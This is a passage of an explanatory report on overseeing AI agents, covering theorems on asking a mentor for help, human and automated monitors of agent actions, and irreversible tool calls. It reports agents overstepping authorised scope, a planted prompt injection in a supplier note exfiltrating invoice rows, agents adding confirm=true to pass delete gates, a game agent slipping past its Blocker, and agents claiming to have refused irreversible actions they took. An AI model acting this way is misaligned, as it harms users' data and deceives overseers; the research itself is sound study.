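The negative theorem shows that these assumptions alone are not enough. If an agent's number of queries grows sublinearly in T, there is a worst case in which its regret approaches 1 as T grows, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the situations arrive at random and the agent knows all of them in advance.

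The proof constructs such a case by representing situations as points on a line and dividing the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The risky action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. Which action is risky follows no pattern from section to section, so the mentor's answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others. If there are many more sections than queries, the agent has to guess in most sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong.

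Narrower sections make each wrong choice less dangerous, because local generalisation limits how fast the risk can rise. The proof therefore uses many more sections than queries, but far fewer sections than steps. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and an L of 1, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query, so the agent makes about 450,000 wrong choices, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

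**The positive theorem.** The result changes if the mentor's policy, meaning the rule that links situations to actions, belongs to a known class that an agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues give two versions of this condition:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This limits how many mistakes even a hostile sequence of situations can force a good learner to make.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the situations are not too concentrated in a small region. VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers.

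The example in the negative proof meets neither condition, because the number of unrelated answers to learn keeps growing with T. If either condition holds, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both go to zero.

The algorithm assigns a weight to each candidate policy. It queries the mentor at random steps and lowers the weight of policies that recommended a different action from the mentor's. At other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights. If the mentor has already chosen the action that policy recommends in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it, and otherwise it queries the mentor.

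The proof relies on learning to limit how often the agent departs from the mentor, and on the similarity check to limit how much harm each departure can do. An action the mentor chose in a similar situation can't be much more dangerous in the current one. For longer runs, the algorithm requires closer similarity, and the total harm shrinks to zero. The stricter standard doesn't lead to endless queries because the mentor's earlier answers gradually cover the range of situations.

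However, people also deploy agents to achieve goals, not only to avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that also seek reward, in environments where some changes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. They illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without help.

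The proof has three stages. The first shows that a learning algorithm designed to receive the correct answer at every step can still learn when it receives answers only at a random sample of steps. The second adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, which produces an agent that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that the same agent earns almost as much reward per step as its mentor. This last stage works because the agent never sees payoffs, so its safety guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including functions based on the chance of moving into particular states. The total shortfall in reward can still grow, but the average per step goes to zero.

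### From the theorems to real agents

The negative theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety with occasional supervision and no further assumptions. It doesn't prove that a company must watch its file-tidying agent forever, because it concerns a worst case built to be unlearnable, and most companies' files have some order to them. The positive theorems add the further assumptions, some of which are hard to satisfy.

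One is a competent mentor. Regret compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent can have no regret and still cause every disaster its mentor would have caused. Someone who would have confirmed the reset at Prisma's prompt is a poor mentor for an agent deciding whether to reset a database. Plaut and colleagues want a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a task if no such mentor exists. Their mentor also follows a fixed policy and never tires, whereas the modelling in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggests that referring every action to a human reviewer can make an agent less safe.

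Local generalisation is less plausible for computer commands than for many physical tasks. The command that deleted a developer's home directory, for example, looked almost the same as routine cleanup. Plaut and colleagues respond that similarity doesn't have to mean surface resemblance. If the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, then in a good representation, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would be very different. They argue that the agent doesn't need to construct that representation as long as it can tell how far a new case is from earlier ones.

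This is a fair answer mathematically, but most of the practical problem is telling how far away the earlier cases are. The agent in the September incident would have had to know about the links, which it had missed, to recognise that its situation was unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues concede that detecting unfamiliar situations is "far from trivial". The assumption can't be dropped either, because without it, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor's policy class has a finite VC dimension.

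The guarantees also take a long time to become useful. In the 2025 paper, the main term in the limit on the query rate is T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, this is about 3% after a million steps. With ten, it is about 53%, and it would not fall to 10% until the agent had taken 10^22 steps. These figures leave out the constants, and a worst-case limit may be far above what a real agent needs. However, describing a company's file server well would take more than ten dimensions, so the limit would fall even more slowly there.

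Engineers can obtain a weaker guarantee with current methods. *CORA* (2026) describes a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps. The safeguard scores the risk of each proposed action and uses labelled examples to set a cut-off below which the agent may act without help. If new actions resemble the examples statistically, the expected rate of harmful actions that the agent carries out without help stays below a chosen level, such as 1%.

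A rate of 1% would allow 100 harmful actions in every 10,000 on average, though not all harm is irreversible. Lowering the rate to 1 in a million would require at least 999,999 labelled examples under CORA's formula, even if the agent took no harmful action in any of them.

### The cost of training a monitor by hand

The human labour needed to label examples was already an obstacle when Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to automate a human supervisor in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched an AI system learn to play Atari video games and blocked its catastrophic moves before they took effect. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then supervised the system for another 12 to 24 hours.

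Dying in a video game harms nobody, so the researchers had to decide what counted as a catastrophe:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

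Even after a fiftyfold reduction, the system still died about once every 10,000 frames. An earlier version of the Blocker did much worse. The system had learned that dying at the right moment let it repeat the first level and score more points. This version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the system found another, in a corner of the screen where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

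They also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. The system never entirely stopped causing them. In Pong, it seemed to forget the penalty once it had avoided catastrophes for a while.

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time, C, needed to train a Blocker:

C = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, each observation took 0.8 seconds, one in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, so supervision took a little over four hours. A safer system takes longer to supervise because its catastrophes are rarer. Once the Pong player had learned to avoid them, they occurred about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated that supervision would take at least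 a year.

If an agent would cause one irreversible loss in every 10,000 tool calls, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each call would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to see 120 losses. Developers now build many monitors from language models that already know what a deletion command does, so they don't need to teach that concept. But measuring how often such a monitor misses a rare loss in ordinary use still requires finding enough of those losses.

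Supervision was also easier in the experiments than real supervision would be. The researchers slowed the games down so that a person could keep up, and they chose catastrophes that the supervisor could avert at the last moment, without having to trace them back to an earlier mistake.

### How much review a set reliability takes

More recent studies measure how much work people would have to review to reach a given level of reliability. Pal and Bhattacharya used records of about 250,000 purchases, averaging about six recorded steps each. They asked which steps an agent could take alone if it referred a decision to a person whenever the situation was rare, the sum was large or past practice varied too much.

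Under one setting, 72.2% of steps needed no review, but only 49.6% of purchases could be completed without any. A stricter setting lowered those shares to 53.3% and 7.1%. A company told that its agent handles most steps alone may therefore underestimate how many purchases still need a person's attention.

In a simulation of a company's purchasing, the agent always took the step that had most often come next in the past. With an average of 1.90 human decisions per purchase, 45.2% of purchases finished without an error. Raising the average to 3.02 increased the share only to 55.6%. A modern language model might do considerably better than this agent. The study counted any departure from what the company had actually done as an error, although some departures may have been harmless. It also assumed that people always decided correctly.

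*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 current AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer, and answers with confidence below a cut-off went to a person. The researchers chose the cut-offs on half of the cases and tested them on the other half. They required statistical evidence that each AI system and its human reviewers together were right at least 76% of the time.

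| System | Right without review | Answers sent to a person | Met the 76% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | Yes |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | Only with everything reviewed |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Its stated confidence was a worse guide to its mistakes. Sonnet 5 was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Guessing would give 50%, and the best system reached 71%. Even in the half of its answers that each system was most confident about, 16% to 26% were wrong, depending on the system.

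Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons at a single target are noisy. Some systems use only a few confidence levels, so a small change in the cut-off can send a large batch of answers to review. The overall trend is clearer. When the researchers raised the target to 85%, every system needed a person to review more than 90% of its answers.

A hospital could later correct many wrong answers about old medical records, so these mistakes are not equivalent to irreversible losses. The targets are also far below the reliability that prevention would need over thousands of actions. But an agent that asks for help only when its confidence is low would face the same difficulty, because it would make many of its mistakes without asking.

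The steep rise in review also reflects Chatrath and colleagues' assumption, which they did not test, that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. No system's unreviewed answers were more than 90% reliable at any cut-off, so overall accuracy could not exceed 90% even if people reviewed every answer.

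## Can people or automated monitors check every action?

The study of patients' records assumed that human reviewers would be right 90% of the time. People who approve an agent's commands seem to be right much less often.

### What people catch

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. Previously, the program asked the user before it ran most commands or changed files. In auto mode, a second AI model judges the agent's actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers.

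A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

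Testers rejected the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected only 6 that auto mode would have allowed, so adding the human check to the automated one would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This decline is *approval fatigue*, in which people who face one request after another stop reading them closely. Even early in a session, testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain all the misses.

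The test setting may explain some of the remaining difference between people and the monitor. People were working in somebody else's test environment, where a bad command could not harm them. A developer guarding the only copy of a customer database would probably read more carefully, but Anthropic did not test that. The company was also evaluating its own product to justify a decision about it, and it chose clearly dangerous commands, which suit a monitor with a list of dangerous operations. The published results also omit how many harmless commands people and the monitor each blocked in this experiment, and a monitor that blocked 89% of all commands would have scored just as well. However, Anthropic's other tests suggest that auto mode does not block harmless commands at anything like that rate, and people would have to do more than six times better on their own projects than they did in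 this experiment to match it.

### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers are inattentive, because even an attentive reviewer will approve nearly everything if nearly everything is safe. Auto-review, the automated monitor in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

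Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because its interviews and survey suggest that users may approve only out of fatigue.

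Anthropic then compared harm in manually approved and auto mode sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database.

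This comparison comes from real work, but nobody assigned users to a mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and the safety systems may not flag both kinds of session equally well. Finally, a model did the grading, and if it misses the same kinds of harm that auto mode misses, auto mode will look safer than it is.

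People do better under easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or rejected each of 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, and participants blocked 59.6% of this overreach. The prompts were few and in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved suspicion, whereas a developer may see hundreds of technical commands with nothing wrong in any of them.

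Even so, 12 of the 34 participants let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch. Some other approvals were probably not mistakes. Thirty participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome.

For a second group in the same study, a model filtered the requests. It passed ten of the 18 actions to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach, but the participants made the final decision and approved these seven 46% of the time. A third group, which wrote standing rules beforehand, blocked less overreach than either of the other two.

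### What an approval screen shows

Reviewers sometimes approve actions by mistake because the screen doesn't show the information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Midway through, the agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier copying and to the user's restriction.

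The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 assigned to each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the call added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
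| User's instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact transfer, and an explanation that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, so sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The reviewer decides whether this breaks the restriction.

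Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests when the facts were rearranged, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. With 20 people per screen, the study was too small to show whether rearranging the facts helped. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, where a consequence screen should be most useful, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and the same number with the consequence screen.

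The study also provides little evidence about fatigue. Each session lasted about 20 minutes and half of the requests were harmful, so volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Even so, volunteers using the best screen approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests and took twice as long over each decision as people who saw only a short description.

### When more prompts make an agent less safe

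If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about harmless actions has a cost. *Oversight Has a Capacity* turns this idea into a simple model. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ earlier reviews is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of C reviews. Each review beyond C lowers the chance of detection by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would reach the floor after 65 reviews.

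The model combines this reviewer with an automated monitor that scores 125 actions for risk and refers those above a cut-off. Dangerous actions get through without review if the cut-off is too high, but if it is too low, the reviewer gets so many referrals that they tire and approve dangerous actions. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest policy referred 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was referred. Doubling the capacity to 50 raised the safest referral rate to 72%, which let 22% of dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when every action was referred.

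The reviewers are simulated, and the result depends on the assumed fatigue. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands over time, but they started at about 17%, not 100%. When reviewers catch so little to begin with, further prompts can do less damage. About two-thirds of the 125 actions also counted as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The model gives good reason to think extra prompts can do harm, but a company can't use it to work out how many are too many.

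It also isn't always clear which actions should trigger a prompt. The same study had a language model play three reviewers of different temperaments and label the 125 actions. The cautious reviewer considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree more, but a company that wants all risky actions referred still has to decide whose idea of risk to use.

### How Claude Code's monitor decides

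Anthropic describes up to three stages that a proposed tool call goes through in auto mode:

1. **Allow rules.** Calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do calls covered by a narrow rule that the user has written, and edits to files inside the project.
2. **Fast filter.** Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a separate model. The model answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
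3. **Reasoning.** If the filter objects, the model considers the same material again, this time working through its reasons. It compares the call with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.

When the monitor blocks a call, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user to intervene.

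The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to a bad decision. It also does not receive the results of earlier calls, because a file or web page might contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the monitor sometimes lacks facts it needs. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the monitor can't tell whether that ID came from a search or the agent made it up. When Anthropic included the missing material, the monitor became worse at catching overreach. A version that received only the tool calls missed the least overreach but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

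The error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026 show what each stage contributes:

| | False alarms in 10,000 real calls | Misses in 52 real cases of overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. With the filter alone, Anthropic would have had fewer misses but blocked about one harmless call in twelve.

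The monitor missed dangerous actions mainly because it made the mistake described earlier, reading a vague request as consent to a dangerous action. It also sometimes treated the user's approval of one action as approval of the next similar one. Anthropic tried rewriting the monitor's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The 17% is a rough figure. With 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30% because of sampling error alone. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee rejected an action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

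Even at the better figure from August, monitoring falls well short of prevention. The agent from the accumulation example, which had a 1 in 10,000 risk per call, had about a 63% chance of causing at least one loss over 10,000 unchecked calls. A reviewer who stopped 13.6% of losses, the testers' rate, would lower that chance to about 58%. A monitor that stopped 83% would lower it to about 16%, and one that stopped 89% to about 10%. Over a million calls, the 89% monitor would still miss about 11 losses. These calculations assume that the test results carry over to irreversible losses, which nobody has shown.

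### Why vague requests defeat the monitor

An independent test in the spring produced a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent was allowed to act on. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files, and similar items belonging to other people or systems were nearby. An answer key listed the permitted targets for each request.

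The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond the key. Auto mode let 115 of those (81%) through. It also blocked about a fifth of the permitted changes. The share of tasks the agent completed safely rose only from 29.7% without the monitor to 32.8% with it.

Some of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from file edits, which auto mode doesn't review inside a project. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in ordinary project files. When the agent couldn't find the command for removing an item, it often edited the list instead. All 51 forbidden edits of this kind went through. Being able to reverse an edit later helps little if changing the file immediately changes a running system. Excluding the edits, the miss rate is still 70.3%.

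The choice of targets also affects the results. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases came from everyday work. A command that deletes one colleague's branch looks more like routine tidying than one that deletes everything. Auto mode missed 94.4% of violations when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, although the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests measure different workloads.

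*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in November, ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Claude Code's monitor missed 54% of the forbidden actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. These figures don't rank the products fairly, because each monitor judged only its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent attempted 24 forbidden actions while Codex's attempted 84.

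Yang and colleagues then looked for the rule that forbade each action. For 132 of the 143 actions, it appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier calls, so a monitor given only that information could hardly have enforced it. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not include that limit. Ji and colleagues had described their key as a mechanical application of the limits in each prompt, which seems wrong for many of these tasks.

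Giving the monitors stronger models produced no improvement for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the detailed review requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. For the same reason, it blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

The researchers next added one sentence to each request, stating whose items the agent could change and in which part of the system. The monitors' miss rates on the 132 actions with unstated rules fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also fell. When nine models judged the recorded actions under a common procedure, the sentence lowered misses from 58% to 9%, and adding the results of earlier calls lowered them further to 2%. Without the sentence, those results did not help, because they could show that a file belonged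 to Alice but not that Alice's files were off limits.

The sentence helped the agents even more than the monitors. When all three agents repeated the tasks with it, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

| Test of Claude Code's monitor | Forbidden or dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overreach, March | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
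| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands, August | 11% of 1,053 | Not published |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | 8% of 24 | 2% |

The improvement with stated limits is probably close to the best a real user could achieve. Yang and colleagues wrote the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. A user would have to think of the right limit before anything went wrong, and even a stated limit did not protect the developer's files in the September incident.

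Monitors also make some errors when the rule is available to them. In one run, Codex's monitor judged 30 actions to be poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. In nearly every case, its stated reasons included that the action was small in scale or could be reversed. Monitors can also reach different verdicts on the same action. In three rounds of judging the same 24 forbidden actions, Claude Code's monitor missed 13, 10 and 16.

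These results leave one good argument for asking a person. The user who wants old experiment files deleted knows she doesn't mean Alice's files, even if she didn't think to say so. If she reads the list of files before approving the deletion, she can catch a mistake that no monitor could identify from the request, but it is hard to get her to read it.

### What constant watching costs

Approving every action takes a lot of work. Volunteers using Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, a person supervising an agent that makes 200 calls a day would spend nearly two hours on approvals, and supervising five such agents would take more than a working day. Volunteers shown the short description took half as long but approved more than half of the harmful requests.

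The agent also has to wait for each approval. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, points out that frequent approvals prevent a user from starting a large task and walking away. An agent that needs permission overnight will do nothing until somebody wakes up, so a company that planned to run it overnight may switch the prompts off.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that monitoring an agent also weakens the abilities that monitoring requires. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps, following its plan and anticipating side effects, all from text that arrives faster than they can read it. They fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the longer-term effect in 1983 as an irony of automation, in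 which operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are least prepared when it fails.

Much of the evidence for this comes from other kinds of automation and from people using chatbots, so it is less direct than the tester experiment. The paper supports keeping people in oversight, and recommends deliberate pauses at important points, rotating reviewers and training that maintains skills. Its argument also raises a problem for automated monitors, because a person who steps in only when a monitor can't resolve a case will have had even less practice than one who approved actions all day.

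Constant monitoring also exposes private information. If an agent handles a manager's correspondence, a colleague who approves each reply reads the manager's mail. An automated monitor avoids the need for a human reader, but it still has to receive the instructions and tool calls, which may contain names, salaries or medical details. Keeping a record of everything the agent did, as Hossain and colleagues' screen requires, creates another collection of sensitive data to protect. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* were already unsure how agents used their data.

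How much more data a monitor exposes depends on who runs it. Anthropic's *permission modes* page explains that Anthropic's servers can review actions as part of the requests that a Claude Code session already sends to the model, so the company receives little extra data. Using another developer's model as the monitor might reduce shared errors but would disclose the work to a second company. Accuracy and privacy also conflict. Yang and colleagues found that monitors with clear rules missed fewer violations when they received the results of earlier calls, which in an office would include the contents of files.

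### Moving the work to machines

The usual reply to these objections is that machines can check the actions, which answers the complaint about labour well. OpenAI reports that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Most of Codex's actions run inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can affect, and Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond it. OpenAI uses a separate agent for these reviews because the main agent is trained to finish its task, which can lead it to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle.

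False alarms create little extra work for people. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, an agent making 200 calls a day would average less than one false alarm a day, and it can usually try another approach without involving a person. Automated review can also be quick. The rule-based monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' screen, which makes no further calls to a language model, took a median of 24 milliseconds per check. When used to block actions, it reduced unauthorised effects in 120 runs from 52 to 6 for one small agent under attack and from 58 to 7 for another. However, it detected far fewer violations when part of the record of the agents' actions was missing.

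But the agent in these arrangements is still under continuous oversight. In auto mode, a server reviews every shell command that the allow rules don't cover before it runs, and Claude Code doesn't run the command if the server returns no decision. A company that switches from manual approval has moved the constant checking from its employees to a machine. It now depends on the monitor being available, receiving the right information and making different mistakes from the agent. People still have to state the limits, test the monitor and deal with the cases it can't resolve.

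Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users who follow this advice will review many of the actions most likely to cause permanent loss. Someone who receives two such requests a week may well read them more carefully than the testers read their fiftieth prompt, but the experiment did not include anyone in that position.

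## Can checks be kept to the actions that cannot be undone?

Much of the checking that wears people out concerns actions that anyone could reverse. If an agent files an invoice in the wrong folder, somebody can move it to the right one. A company could let such actions run and hold only the permanent ones for approval, which would leave its reviewers with a few decisions that deserve their attention. This would work only if permanent actions are rare and the company can recognise them beforehand.

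### How rare irreversible actions are

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy suggests that irreversible actions are rare. In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls a day would make one or two irreversible ones. A reviewer who spent 33 seconds on each would need about a minute a day, compared with nearly two hours for checking every call.

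The 0.8% figure is an estimate based on Claude's classification of the calls. Anthropic's researchers tested the method on internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Claude often lacked the information to distinguish calls with real effects from calls made in tests. The sample also comes from one provider, and nearly half of it is software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, a coding agent that makes hundreds of small edits counts for far more than an agent that sends one payment.

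A bigger limitation is that Claude judged each call separately. Anthropic can't link its customers' calls into sessions, so the figure misses harm that several calls cause together. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. A reviewer who saw only the flight would have found it well within budget.

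The 0.8% figure is also a poor measure of danger. Most emails to customers are irreversible but harmless. A model would probably have rated the Prisma command in July's incident harmless too, without information on which database it would wipe. The figure can help a company estimate how many checks it might need, but not how many losses those checks would prevent.

### When people and agents stop the work

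Experienced users of Claude Code already check selectively, approving fewer actions one by one and interrupting more often. Claude Code also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic regards these stops as an important kind of oversight and trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

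Few of the stops have much to do with irreversibility. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. People also interrupted Claude mostly for practical reasons, such as to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions) or because it was slow or doing too much (17%). Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

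Whether an agent stops at the right moment depends partly on what its tools show it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to take irreversible actions, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations matched that name. When the search listed both, 36 older models went ahead without asking in 20% of runs. When it listed only one but gave the total as two, they went ahead in 54%.

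Three of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI never went ahead in either case. But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of a second, they went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs. A search tool that listed every match would have helped, but better judgement alone wouldn't have, because the models had no reason to suspect a mistake.

Other tests have found weaknesses in agents' judgement. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses paired tasks to test whether agents know when not to act. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A company can't rely on such an agent to decide which of its own actions need approval.

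### What tools declare about themselves

The software around the agent could decide instead, using labels on the tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. A *server* offers the tools, and a *host*, the application the user works in, passes the agent's calls to the server. The server can label each tool as read-only or destructive. Under the standard, hosts should not trust these labels unless they trust the server.

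*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools it examined had no labels. Each server labelled either all of its tools or none, and 122 of the 194 servers labelled none.

Trofimov and Novikov counted 98,291 tools and found labels on 74% of them, but 45% of the tools came from a single publisher that labels everything. Only 12.9% of all tools carried a meaningful statement about whether they were destructive, and 3.1% were labelled destructive. The 12.9% figure understates how useful the labels are, because it leaves out tools labelled read-only, which a host could safely let through if the label is true.

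Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, paired 269 tools that can delete data, send messages, move money or run commands with each of 25 open-source applications. Under default settings, 60.7% of the pairs would let the tool run without human approval. They estimated that this share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked for approval unless the tool was labelled safe.

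The drawback is many more prompts. Among pairs involving a harmless tool with an alarming name or description, the share that trigger a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The 5.4% that still escaped approval would consist of destructive tools wrongly labelled as safe. These are shares of possible pairs, not of actual calls, so they don't show how many prompts a user would see in a day.

Some servers reject any delete call that doesn't include `confirm=true`, but the agent can add that setting itself. In tests with planted instructions to delete a second note, models added the setting and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts, although the planted text never mentioned the setting. Prisma's `--accept-data-loss` option has the same weakness.

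### Five classes of reversibility

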